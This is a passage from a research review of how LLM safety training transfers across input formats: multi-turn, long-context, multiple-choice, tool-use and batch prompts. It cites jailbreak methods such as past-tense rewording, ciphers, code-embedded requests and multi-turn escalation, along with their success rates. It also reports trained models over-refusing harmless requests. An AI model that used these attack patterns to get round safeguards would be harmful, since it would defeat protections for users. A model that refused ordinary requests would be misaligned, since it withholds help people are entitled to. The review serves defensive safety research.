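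Part of the growing separation that Husieva and Alvarez found may come from the text itself, because attack software wrote the harmful conversations and later messages tend to state the aim more openly. They also found that merging a conversation into one message generally made harm harder to detect, which is difficult to reconcile with Bullwinkel and colleagues' nearly identical activations. However, the two studies measured at different tokens, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had only five conversations.

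Each hypothesis may hold for some inputs and not others. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined three kinds of single-prompt attack on Llama 3.1 8B. One weakened the refusal signal and left the harm signal strong, another weakened the harm signal, and the third weakened both. In all three, signs of harm reappeared in the activations while the model was writing its answer, too late to prevent that answer.

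### Changing the signal

A drop in a signal when refusals fail may be a cause of the failure or only a symptom. Two studies went beyond measurement and changed the model's internal processing in an arrangement where refusals had failed.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave models questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, either on their own or with four possible answers. Llama 3.1 8B almost never refused the multiple-choice version. For questions it usually refused on their own, adding the answer options lowered the cosine similarity between its activations and the refusal direction from 0.11–0.12 to about 0.04, close to the 0.03 measured for harmless prompts.

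They then switched off the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that most favoured the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a typical first word of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. This is causal evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, though only about a third of the lost probability went to the refusal word. The instruction to reply with a letter was the main trigger, so this is a case of competing objectives more than of an unfamiliar layout. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B.

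Gupta and colleagues studied prompts that offered the model tools, such as one for making a bank transfer. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in plain chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The refusal projection fell in four of the five models, and a lower projection predicted unsafe calls in all five. But restoring the projection to its value in plain chat prevented only 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, and less than half in most of the models. When an unsafe call was prevented, the model usually made no call at all instead of a safer one.

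If a weak refusal signal were the only cause of the unsafe calls, restoring it should have prevented nearly all of them. The test is not fully decisive, because in some of these models the direction had already failed to control refusals in plain chat, so the researchers may have restored the wrong quantity.

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that the harm and refusal signals would rise together, and the average attack success rate fell to less than a quarter of its original level in both main models. Such a drop would be expected if the models had been recognising harm without acting on it. But the training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which could account for part of the improvement.

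### Using single-question directions elsewhere

The shot, multiple-choice and tool studies each measured refusal, or a mixture of refusal and harm, so they can't show whether the models failed to recognise harm. Kim and colleagues' probes for batch prompts detected harm at the question but much less at the end of the prompt, which suggests that the models recognised the harm but didn't refuse. The evidence for conversations is mixed.

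Most of these measurements also come from open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, because outsiders can't inspect the activations of the leading commercial models. Larger models may separate harm from refusal differently.

A direction extracted from single questions may also detect harm poorly in other input structures. In Husieva and Alvarez's tests, directions extracted from conversations detected harm in conversations more reliably than directions extracted from single requests. Directions extracted from one attack method also worked less well on the other methods.

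However, a classifier can fail on long inputs even when the model's activations still contain the information needed to classify them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the activations of Google's Gemini. One trained directly on long inputs had an error rate of 2.38%, but training it was 22 times as expensive as training on short inputs. A redesigned classifier trained only on short inputs did almost as well, with an error rate of 2.53%.

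An experimenter could repeat Arditi and colleagues' two tests in a new structure before relying on a projection there. For batch prompts, the experimenter would add the single-question direction to harmless batches and remove it from batches in which the model refuses the harmful item. If refusals changed as they do for single questions, the direction would be valid for batches too.

The experimenter could then run the same harmful request alone and in the batch, measuring the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal just before the reply. If only the refusal signal were weaker in the batch, that would suggest that the model recognises the harm but doesn't act on it, and strengthening the refusal signal should bring refusals back. If both signals were weaker, the experimenter could restore only the harm signal and see whether refusals returned.

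## Training experiments that leave a structure out or put it in

Measurements inside a finished model can show that a refusal signal has weakened, but not whether a gap in the safety data weakened it. Retraining experiments can test this. If refusals fail in an input structure when experimenters leave it out of the safety data, and return when they add it, the gap is the likely cause.

### The ideal hold-out design

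The two structures could be, for example, single questions and conversations. The experimenter trains four copies of one model: one on safety data written as single questions, one on safety data written as conversations, one on half of each, and one on no safety data. The three safety sets use the same harmful requests, the same replies and the same number of replies, so they differ only in structure. The experimenter then tests every copy in both structures, using new harmful requests, with harmless ones as controls.

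The results give a ratio for each direction:

transfer from A to B = gain on B after training on A ÷ gain on B after training on B

Suppose the untrained copy refuses 20% of harmful requests in conversations, the copy trained on single questions refuses 40%, and the copy trained on conversations refuses 80%. Transfer from single questions to conversations is then (40 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20), or one third. Transfer is symmetric if the ratio from conversations to single questions is also one third.

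The ratio means little if the starting model already refuses nearly every question asked on its own, because training can then add almost no refusals on A. The starting model should therefore have no refusal training, or only refusal training whose contents are known. Leaving out one of the copies also limits the conclusions, as it did when Kim and colleagues retrained models only on batch prompts.

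### From short inputs to long ones

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) came close to this design in *LongSafety*, a training dataset that shares its name with the benchmark by Lu and colleagues. It has about 17,000 examples, averaging 40,900 tokens, each with a long context, a question and a safe reply. In most of the tasks only the question is a problem, while in the others some or all of the context is harmful.

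Huang and colleagues also made a short version that kept the questions and replies but left out the long contexts. They mixed each version in equal parts with LongAlign, a collection of long inputs unrelated to safety. One copy of a model was therefore trained on long inputs and on refusals after short inputs, but never on a refusal after a long input, which the other copy did see. For comparison, they also mixed LongAlign with two widely used collections of short safety data, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails.

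The table gives safety scores in percent for two models that newer ones have since replaced. The long test uses inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, and the short test consists of harmful requests in jailbreak prompts.

| Safety data added | Llama 3.1 8B, long | Qwen2.5 7B, long | Llama 3.1 8B, short | Qwen2.5 7B, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2 | 51.4 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 52.3 | 12.3 | 10.7 |
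| BeaverTails | 46.4 | 50.8 | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| LongSafety without its contexts | 50.4 | 59.1 | 13.8 | 14.7 |
| LongSafety | 54.5 | 63.7 | 33.7 | 35.7 |

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, roughly half or more of the safety benefit transferred from short examples to long inputs. This is weaker than their conclusion that short safety data and general long data together cannot produce safety on long inputs. Measured from the untrained models, the short version achieved 64% of the full version's gain for Llama and 62% for Qwen. The comparison lacks the proper baseline, a copy trained on LongAlign alone. Using the HH-RLHF or BeaverTails copy instead gives ratios between 49% and 64%.

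All three short datasets lack long contexts, so most of the difference between them must come from their content. For Llama, the results with HH-RLHF and the short version of LongSafety differ by 5.7 points, more than the 4.1 points between the short and full versions. A developer who replaced HH-RLHF with long safety data and saw an improvement could easily attribute it to length when it came mostly from better-matched questions.

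The long test also measures refusal in an odd way. The model picks one of four answers, and its score is the share of questions on which it picks the safe one. The training examples ask for free text, so the test changes the form of the answer as well as the length of the input. Epifantsev and colleagues found that the multiple-choice form alone can suppress refusals in the same Llama model.

Another result suggests that the training taught the models something broader than the tasks it contained. Half of the ten test tasks also appear in the training data, but all six models that Huang and colleagues trained on LongSafety without LongAlign improved more on the other half. Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.5 points on the familiar tasks and 12.0 on the new ones, and Qwen2.5 7B gained 3.2 and 23.0. The models may have learned a general preference for the most cautious option, which would help on any multiple-choice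 safety test. The experiment did not check this with harmless questions in the same format.

The gains also persisted when the researchers raised the limit on test inputs above the training maximum of 32,000 tokens. Qwen2.5 7B scored 64.8% with a 64,000-token limit and 64.6% with a 128,000-token one, compared with about 50% before training. Llama's gain shrank from 3.4 points to 1.4. But the test items average 41,900 tokens, so most can't have come near the 128,000-token limit.

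### From single questions to conversations

Going from single questions to conversations seems harder. *SaFeR-Steer*, published in April 2026, trained small models that accept images and text. The researchers started with single questions about images and had other models expand them into conversations of up to ten turns. One model played the user and escalated the requests, while another wrote the replies. The researchers kept a conversation for SFT only if every reply was safe and the replies were helpful on average, which left 12,934 conversations averaging 6.2 turns.

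Reinforcement learning followed, on 2,000 further conversations. For each one, the model being trained went through five versions of the dialogue. A tutor model scored each of its replies and wrote the next attack in response. The reward for a whole conversation was

λ × (score of the worst turn) + (1 − λ) × (average score of all turns)

with λ between 0 and 1, so a single bad reply lowered the reward even in a conversation that otherwise went well. Training then favoured the versions with above-average rewards.

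The most informative experiment compares single-turn and multi-turn training data for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The table shows the share of test conversations that passed on safety, both averaged over five test sets and for the set where results differed most.

| Training | Average of five sets | STEER-MMSafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| Single-turn SFT | 21.8% | 18.3% |
| Single-turn SFT, then reinforcement learning | 17.1% | 6.3% |
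| Multi-turn SFT | 41.6% | 50.4% |
| Multi-turn SFT, then reinforcement learning | 55.5% | 69.0% |

By the ratio above, 32% of the gain on single questions transferred to conversations after SFT, but only 11% did after reinforcement learning. On STEER-MMSafe, reinforcement learning with single-turn data lowered the score from 18.29% to 6.30%, erasing most of the SFT gain. Of the other four sets, the score fell on two and rose by less than one point on two. A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning optimised the replies for isolated questions and weakened habits that had carried over to conversations.

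These percentages are pass rates, not refusal rates. The judge rated every reply from −3 to 3, and a conversation passed only if its average was at least 2.8. A bare refusal scores 0, and a correct refusal that lectures the user scores 2. A six-turn conversation with two lectures therefore fails with an average of 2.67, even if the other four replies score 3 and the model did nothing harmful. The fall to 6.30% could mean that the model complied more often or that it refused more curtly. Helpfulness on the same set fell from 41.0% to 19.2%, which is compatible with both explanations.

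The multi-turn models probably also had more to learn from. A six-turn conversation contains six replies to imitate, so a fair single-turn set would need six times as many examples. The training and test conversations also came from the same process, so a model trained on that style of dialogue should do better on the test. Results on SafeMT, an outside benchmark, suggest that the gains don't depend on this similarity. Full multi-turn training cut the ASR there from 25.6% to 6.2% in two-turn conversations. The drop was smaller in eight-turn conversations, from 33.5% to 20.8%, although about half of the SFT conversations had seven turns or more.

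*SaFeR-Steer* also tested models that had received earlier, single-turn safety training, and describes their results in conversations as a collapse. That description seems too strong given the next table, which again covers the 3B model.

| Training | Single-turn safety | Multi-turn safety | Gain over no training, single / multi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 12.6% | |
| TIS | 73.2% | 26.9% | 24.9 / 14.4 |
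| SPA-VL | 73.5% | 23.8% | 25.2 / 11.3 |
| SaFeR-VLM | 72.0% | 32.4% | 23.7 / 19.8 |
| Multi-turn SFT | 79.9% | 41.6% | 31.6 / 29.1 |
| Multi-turn SFT and reinforcement learning | 81.8% | 55.6% | 33.5 / 43.0 |

The model without safety training also lost 36 points between the two tests, so much of the fall comes from a harder test with a different pass mark. The three single-turn methods (second to fourth rows) still improved multi-turn safety by 11 to 20 points, but training on multi-turn data improved both multi-turn and single-turn safety by more.

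Most of the benefit came from including conversations in the training data rather than from adapting the attacks to the model. Replacing the tutor's adaptive attacks with scripted ones lowered average multi-turn safety only from 55.6% to 51.1%, while removing the initial SFT on conversations lowered it to 24.5%.

### A counter-case with 400 single questions

*TRACE*, published in October 2026, reached a different result with far less data. It trained five open models only on the 400 single-turn preference examples described earlier, then tested them with seven multi-turn attacks. Two of the attacks replay fixed messages, and five adapt to the model's replies. It also trained the same models on the same examples with seven established training methods, including SFT and DPO. The table shows the average ASR across the seven attacks.

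| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | Best established method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 62.3% | 58.7% | 59.0% | 53.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 60.3% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56.4% | 53.7% | 55.0% | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | – | 51.3% | 55.6% | 42.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 47.1% | 59.2% | 58.3% | 54.7% | 34.4% |

(The published figures for the original Qwen3.5 27B are identical to those for Llama 3.1 8B on all seven attacks, apparently through a copying error, so the table omits them.)

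SFT and DPO on single questions barely improved safety in conversations. On Qwen3.6 27B, all seven established methods made the model less safe in conversations. Single-turn reinforcement learning had a similar effect in one part of *SaFeR-Steer*. The new method had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) for every combination of model and attack. All the methods used the same examples, so the difference must come from how each method trained on them.

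### How the objective differs from ordinary preference training

DPO compares whole responses, so it can strengthen the preference for a refusal by changing the probabilities of a few tokens and leaving the rest of the harmful answer as likely as before. *TRACE* works on individual tokens and treats the refusal and the harmful answer separately.

It begins with two frozen copies of the model. One is the original, and the other is a version from which someone has removed the refusal direction found by the method of Arditi and colleagues. For each token in the preferred refusal, the method computes

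r_j = log p(token j | original) − log p(token j | copy without refusal direction)

A high value means that the token depends on the model's ability to refuse. The method then works backwards from the end of the refusal and gives each token part of the credit for what follows:

G_j = r_j + λ G_{j+1}

with λ = 0.5 in the main experiments. The table shows the effect for a three-word refusal with invented values of r.

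| Token | r (own contrast) | G (including later tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 2.3 = 1.35 |
| cannot | 2.0 | 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.3 |
| help | 0.6 | 0.6 |

"I" ranks lowest of the three tokens on its own contrast because many helpful answers also begin with it, but it ranks above "help" once it receives credit for leading to "cannot". The method turns these values into weights between about 0.5 and 1.5 and trains the model to imitate the refusal, as SFT does, but with more emphasis on tokens with higher weights. This may help in conversations because the first words of a refusal determine how the reply continues, whatever came before it.

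In the rejected, harmful response, the method selects up to ten positions where the probability of the harmful token has risen most relative to the original model. At each position, it builds a target from that token and the model's ten most likely tokens at that point in training, then trains the model away from the target. This is meant to keep the model from replacing one harmful word with another.

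The paper's own derivation doesn't fully match that aim. Under that derivation, a training step lowers the raw scores of the alternatives only where the target tokens together hold less than half of the probability, and raises those scores where the target tokens hold more. A language model's ten most likely tokens usually hold well over half, so at most positions this part probably suppresses the one harmful token and promotes its alternatives, some of which may be safe.

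Finally, the method penalizes the size of the loss's gradient to keep training from changing the model more than necessary. Other methods protect a model's general abilities by mixing in ordinary examples. Without the penalty, the average ASR for Llama 3.1 8B fell further, to 20.9%, but scores on two general tests were 2.4 and 3.8 points below the original model's.

Removing the other parts one at a time shows that the token weights matter most. For Llama, dropping the weighted imitation of refusals raised the average ASR from 27.1% to 50.4%, and dropping the treatment of harmful responses raised it to 34.9%. Adding the weighted part to ordinary DPO lowered ASR from 58.9% to 41.3%. Passing credit backwards also lowered ASR, from 43.6% with λ = 0, where each token counts only for itself, to 40.3% with λ = 0.9.

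### How much of the result is transfer

This sharp optimum raises the concern that tuning inflated the Llama figure, because the researchers chose their settings for Llama on the same tests that they report. But similar settings gave almost equally good results on the other four models, so tuning may not explain the overall effect. The new method also trained without the cap on gradient size that the established methods used, which could have allowed it to change the models more.

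Over-refusal accounts for part of the improvement. Before the training, Llama refused 5.5% of harmless prompts that look harmful, and afterward it refused 17.2%. With a weaker gradient penalty, it refused 12.2% of these prompts and had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 31.3%. One of the established methods refused nearly as many (11.8%) but had an ASR of 59.3%, so over-refusal can't explain all of the improvement.

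However, the harmless prompts were all single questions. A model that tended to refuse in any multi-turn conversation on a sensitive subject would pass this check and also do well against multi-turn attacks. A possible example is a published test conversation in which the user asks about common criticisms of political leaders, and then which of them people direct at the current president. The model refuses and calls such criticism illegal or harmful, and the judge counts the refusal as a successful defence. Testing the model on harmless conversations that resemble the attacks would show how often this happens.

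A more basic problem is that all five models had already been through safety training whose content is unknown. The token weights depend on the refusal direction that this earlier training created, so the 400 examples may have strengthened refusals learned from conversations in the earlier data. Repeating the experiment on a model with documented, single-turn safety data would settle this. A model with no refusal training wouldn't work, because it would have no refusal direction to remove.

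The method also fails to stop many attacks. X-Teaming, which used about 70 turns per request, still succeeded on 76.7% of requests to Qwen3.5 9B and on an average of 54.0% across the five models.

### From conversations back to single questions

In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models on conversations and tested them on single-turn attacks. They used an automated search to attack Llama 3 8B through conversation. Wherever an attack succeeded, they stored the conversation, the harmful reply and a safer reply that the model wrote on reflection. They also stored earlier turns that often led to a successful attack, even if the reply at that point was harmless. They then trained on these pairs with the DPO loss.

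In conversations, the training cut the search's success rate on harmful requests from 36% to 1.5% for Llama 3 8B, the model that had supplied the data. Training on the same data cut the rate from 44.5% to 5.5% for Llama 3 70B, but only from 78.5% to 47.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows the ASR of four single-turn attacks before and after the training.

| Single-turn attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 7B |
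|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording by another model | 9.5% → 0% | 22% → 0% | 19% → 2% |
| Cipher | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 68.5% → 43% |
| Request hidden in code | 27.5% → 26% | 59% → 48.5% | 35.5% → 31.5% |
| Other languages | 80% → 42.5% | 63.5% → 41% | 75% → 75.5% |

Refusals learned from multi-turn conversations transferred almost completely to single prompts in ordinary language, only partly to translated or enciphered requests, and hardly at all to requests in code. The training therefore generalized to a different number of turns but did not make the models robust to unfamiliar forms in general.

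The first result is less impressive than it looks, because many of the training examples end with an explicit harmful question. For each successful attack, Yan and colleagues added the original question, in its plain form, to the end of the conversation. The model was therefore trained to refuse explicit questions that followed some dialogue, then tested on such questions without the dialogue. They also trained no copy on single questions, so the ratio for this direction is unknown. They checked general abilities but not over-refusal, so the model may have reached the zeros by also refusing harmless requests.

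### Is transfer symmetric?

In the results so far, safety training transfers better from larger structures to smaller ones than the reverse. In *LongSafety*, training on short examples gave about half to two-thirds of the benefit of training on long ones when models were tested on long inputs. On short jailbreak prompts, training on long examples outperformed training on short ones by about 20 points in both models. In *SaFeR-Steer*, single-turn SFT achieved a third of the gain from multi-turn training when models were tested on conversations, while models trained on conversations outscored all the single-turn methods on single questions.

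There is good reason to expect refusals to carry over better from long inputs and conversations to single questions than the other way around. If refusals learned from single questions depend on the request coming right before the reply, as Shah and colleagues suggest, they should fail in larger structures. A model trained on long inputs or conversations has to find the harm wherever it is, which also works for a single question. Conversations also contain the simpler structure, since the first reply answers a single message, but this helps less than it might because that message is usually harmless.

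The asymmetry is likely but not established, because the starting models could produce the same pattern without any difference in transfer. They had already learned to refuse single questions, so further training on single questions repeated that training, while training on conversations added something new and left the old refusals in place. The larger structures would then look more useful only because they came second. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to start from a model without refusal training and train each copy on just one structure.

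This uncertainty makes little practical difference to a developer whose model already refuses harmful single questions, because the next safety example should probably be a long input or a conversation either way. The benefit seems limited to the same kind of structure, however, since training on conversations did little to improve refusals of harmful requests in code.

### Can a better objective replace coverage?

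*TRACE* includes a theorem that helps to answer this. It bounds the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation:

unsafe replies ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L

B is the original model's risk in the same conversations. ρ is the share of that risk at points where a training example has the same harmful aim. Δ measures how strongly training suppressed harmful tokens in those examples, and ε measures how much weaker that suppression can be in the conversation than in the example. L is any new risk that training created elsewhere.

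If ρ = 0.8, ε = 0.5, L = 0 and Δ = 3, the bound is 31% of B. If the conversations differ more from the examples, so that ε rises to 1.5, the bound returns to 100% and the guarantee disappears. Raising Δ to 5 brings it back to 31%. In this account, an objective that suppresses more strongly can therefore make up for missing structures. But even unlimited suppression can't make up for missing harmful aims, because the bound can't fall below 1 − ρ, which is 20% here.

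The theorem gives sufficient conditions but doesn't prove that the method meets them, and the researchers did not measure ρ, ε, Δ or L. With only 400 training requests, many test requests can't have had an exact counterpart among them, so ρ may have been small unless "the same harmful aim" covers broad categories.

The results suggest that a different training objective can partly make up for a structure missing from the training data. *TRACE* and *MUSE* both tested 8-billion-parameter Llama models with ActorAttack, a conversational attack. In *TRACE*, which trained on single-turn data, ordinary DPO lowered ASR from 58.2% to 54.8% (a relative reduction of 6%), and the new objective lowered it to 22.1% (62%). *MUSE*, which trained on conversations, lowered it from 14% to 1% (93%). The two tests had very different starting rates, so the gap between 62% and 93% is only a rough indication of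 how much coverage still matters. It is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that training on the missing structure itself with DPO almost eliminated harmful answers to batch prompts.

A firmer answer would come from training four copies of a model whose safety data is documented, one for each combination of objective and data format. The objective would be either ordinary DPO or the new one, and the data would be either single questions or conversations with the same requests and the same number of replies. If the new objective helped only when the model was trained on single questions, it would be a substitute for conversations in the data. If it helped equally with either format, developers would have reason to combine it with conversations. The tests would also need to include harmless conversations.

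## How many safety examples are needed, and how varied

Most studies of the amount and variety of safety data vary the wording, topic or task of single requests, so they don't establish how many examples a developer needs for other input structures, such as conversations or batch prompts. They do show how soon extra examples stop helping and how much over-refusal those examples cause.

### Small sets and diminishing returns

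In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that a few hundred safety examples, or 3% of the fine-tuning data, made early open models such as LLaMA substantially safer. Too many safety examples made the models refuse harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones. Later work found similar results in newer models. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples and concluded that about 1,000 were enough. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding more examples brought diminishing safety gains and more over-refusal.

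Large collections contain a lot of repetition. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gathered 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources, and only 40,961 remained after duplicates and near-duplicates were removed. A model then wrote a reply to each request, with reasoning about the relevant safety policy. The researchers kept the 2,368 examples that got full marks from an automated judge, then cut them to 1,000 while preserving the variety of sources and harms. The table shows the average share of safe answers after training on this set and on SafeChain, an earlier collection.

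| Training data | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 random examples | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1 candidates with middling marks, 1,000 | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Using forty times as many SafeChain examples added at most 5 points, while switching to STAR-1 at the same size added 24 to 26. The switch changed the requests, the reasoning and the filtering at once. The fourth row comes closer to isolating the filtering, which seems to account for 9 to 14 points. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) also reports a large effect from selection. Models trained on 700 well-chosen examples were about as safe as models trained on 21,566 that a keyword rule had picked from the same 40,000.

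Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, tried to measure variety directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features, some of which match a recognisable subject such as biological weapons. They treated a feature as safety-related if it was active more often in safety prompts than in general ones. Their procedure then repeatedly added the prompt with the highest value of

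safety features not yet covered ÷ number of words

Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 10.0% of one set of jailbreak prompts after training on 1,200 prompts chosen this way, compared with 19.7% after training on 1,200 prompts chosen at random from the same pool. The unsafe rate was also lower on the other five tests.

Dividing each prompt's score by its word count would tend to reduce the variety of structures selected. Li, Yu and colleagues did this because the procedure otherwise favoured long prompts, and the resulting model did worse on plain harmful questions. But a prompt that places a harmful question among eleven maths problems adds many words and few safety features, so it would rank near the bottom. A developer could avoid this by running the selection separately within each structure.

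The same study compared random samples of 2,400 examples with the full collections they came from. For Llama, using all 19,000 examples in one collection instead of the sample lowered the average unsafe rate only from 2.3% to 2.0%. Using all 262,000 examples in WildJailbreak, which draws on real users' jailbreak attempts, lowered it from 17.7% to 10.8%. For Qwen3.5 9B, however, the same hundredfold increase left the rate at about 10%.

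### More examples of the same kind

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, trained base versions of Llama 3.1, which had not been through Meta's refusal training, with either 800 or 5,000 refusals of plain harmful requests. The table gives the ASR on plain requests and on four kinds of disguised request.

| Test | 8B, 800 refusals | 8B, 5,000 refusals | 70B, 800 refusals | 70B, 5,000 refusals |
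|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 7.5% | 3.5% | 11.0% | 1.5% |
| Published jailbreak prompts | 31.5% | 45.5% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| Cipher | 50.0% | 58.0% | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| Past tense | 66.0% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion | 84.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% |

Training on more refusals of plain requests helped the models refuse plain requests and requests written in the past tense, but both models became more vulnerable to published jailbreak prompts. The amount of harmless data also grew, from 2,500 examples to 30,000, so the share of refusals in the training data fell from 24% to 14%. That could explain some of the worse results.

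To explain the limits of adding data, Wang, Qin and colleagues borrow an inequality from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how models trained on one kind of data perform on another:

error on new inputs ≤ error on training inputs + distance + λ

The distance measures how differently the model represents the two kinds of input, and λ is an error that no amount of training removes. More examples of plain requests mainly reduce the first term. For the 8B model that term is already about 3.5%, so reducing it to zero would lower the bound by only about 3.5 points. Lowering the bound further requires reducing the distance, which examples in the missing form might do. However, the inequality gives only an upper limit, and the researchers inspected the distance on plots but did not calculate it.

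They also sampled many answers to each prompt to see whether any was safe. For the 8B model trained on 5,000 refusals, ASR fell from 92% with a single answer to 32% with the best of 64 under persuasion, and from 45.5% to 5% under published jailbreaks. They conclude that the model has enough knowledge about safety but doesn't use it consistently.

This is a lenient test. If its answers are independent, a model that complies 95% of the time would still produce at least one safe answer in 64 tries for 96% of requests (1 − 0.95⁶⁴). The experiment therefore shows that the model can still refuse requests in these forms, though refusals may be very rare. That ability is useful for training methods that reinforce good samples.

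### A gap in the past tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) showed that a change as small as moving a request into the past tense can defeat a refusal. A model reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, up to 20 times each. The attack success rate rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama 3 8B. Newer models have since replaced all three. Retries explain part of the increase, but one attempt was enough for 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. Questions about the future worked less well, with rates of 61%, 5% and 11% for the same models.

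They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 refusals of past-tense requests covering 50 harmful aims, and tested it on 50 other aims. They kept the number of refusals fixed across versions and varied only the number of ordinary conversations in the training data.

| Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Share of refusals | ASR, past tense | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 74% | 3% |
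| 19,300 | 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 7,500 | 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 3,500 | 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 900 | 30% | 0% | 61% |

Training on the same 394 refusals left an attack success rate of 24% with one data mix and 0% with another, so the number of safety examples is hard to interpret without knowing how much other data there was. Raising the safety share from 5% to 30% did not improve safety further and nearly tripled over-refusal. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Portuguese model, reports a similar effect. When its developers added refusals without adding general data, the share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6% and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring that share reversed most of the increase.

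Andriushchenko and Flammarion's harmless requests matched the harmful ones in topic but not in tense. The fine-tuned model might therefore refuse innocent questions about the history of crime or warfare more often than the table suggests.

### Gaps between tasks

Changing the task is closer to changing the input structure than changing the tense is, because the same harmful content can appear as something to write, translate or label. In *Multitask Mayhem*, Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on 1,000 harmless examples of one task. For some models, they added 200 safety examples, either all about writing text or drawn from a set covering four tasks. The table gives the ASR for Llama 3.1 8B on about 50 harmful prompts per task.

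| Harmless training task | Safety examples | Text | Code | Translation | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | None | 4% | 90% | 100% | 91% |
| Code | Text only | 0% | 60% | 74% | 67% |
| Code | Four tasks | 0% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Summarising | None | 0% | 33% | 43% | 69% |
| Summarising | Text only | 0% | 0% | 2% | 9% |
| Summarising | Four tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The text-only examples produced 26% of the four-task set's gain on translation and 32% of its gain on classification for the model trained on code, compared with 95% and 89% for the model trained on summaries. How far refusals carry over can therefore depend heavily on the harmless data used in the same training, and a hold-out experiment with only one mix of harmless data could easily give a misleading estimate of transfer.

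If the 200 examples were spread evenly, about 50 per task closed most of the gaps. That is encouragingly few, but Meta had already trained the starting model to refuse harmful requests.

The judge counted any answer to a harmful prompt as a success, including a translation of a hateful sentence. Translators and content moderators need such translations, so some of the apparent gaps are reasonable behaviour. The harmless tests came from ordinary sources such as computer code and stock-market news. The rate of answers on these tests fell by about 12 points in two of the four versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and by at most 4 points in the other models. Harmless translations of offensive material would have been a harder test.

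### Harmless counterparts

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that over-refusal arises because harmful training examples also contain harmless elements. A request for help forging a prescription, for example, may also contain a polite opening, a request to write something and a mention of medicine, and training pairs all of these with a refusal. The researchers removed the harmful part from each training request. A version of Llama 3 with most of its refusals removed declined 4% of these cleaned requests before safety training and 100% after training on refusals alone. The trained model also declined 96% of loose paraphrases that left out many of the original details.

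They then used 248 cleaned requests with helpful answers as the harmless part of the training data. Refusals of one set of borderline harmless requests fell from 96% with about 22,000 general examples to 56% with these 248, while the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The improvement may be unusually large, because the model trained with the general examples also refused 96% of school maths problems, far more than one would expect after ordinary safety training.

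Other studies also find that refusals alone make poor training data. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 refusals of requests for political manipulation. The model's average unsafe rate on general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but its refusals of harmless requests on another test rose from 2% to 74%. In a separate comparison, they added about 5,000 harmless counterparts of the harmful requests. Refusals of new harmless counterparts fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful versions fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. Every test used a single user turn.

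Li, Yu and colleagues varied the mix of harmful and harmless requests in a training set of 2,400 examples. Trained only on harmful requests, Llama refused 56% of harmless test prompts on average and gave unsafe answers to 2% of harmful ones. Trained on half of each, it refused 28% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 4% of the harmful ones. The wording of the replies also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained only on explanations of why a request was harmful, with no explicit refusal, rejected fewer harmless requests at every training set size from 256 to 2,048 examples.

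The same mechanism could teach a model to refuse prompts because of how they are arranged. If every list of questions in the safety data contains a harmful one, the model can learn to refuse lists, much as the models in *When Choices Become Risks* learned to refuse multiple-choice questions. Each harmful batch prompt therefore needs a harmless counterpart with the same length, order and neighbouring questions. For example, the question about forging a prescription could be replaced with one about how pharmacists spot forgeries.

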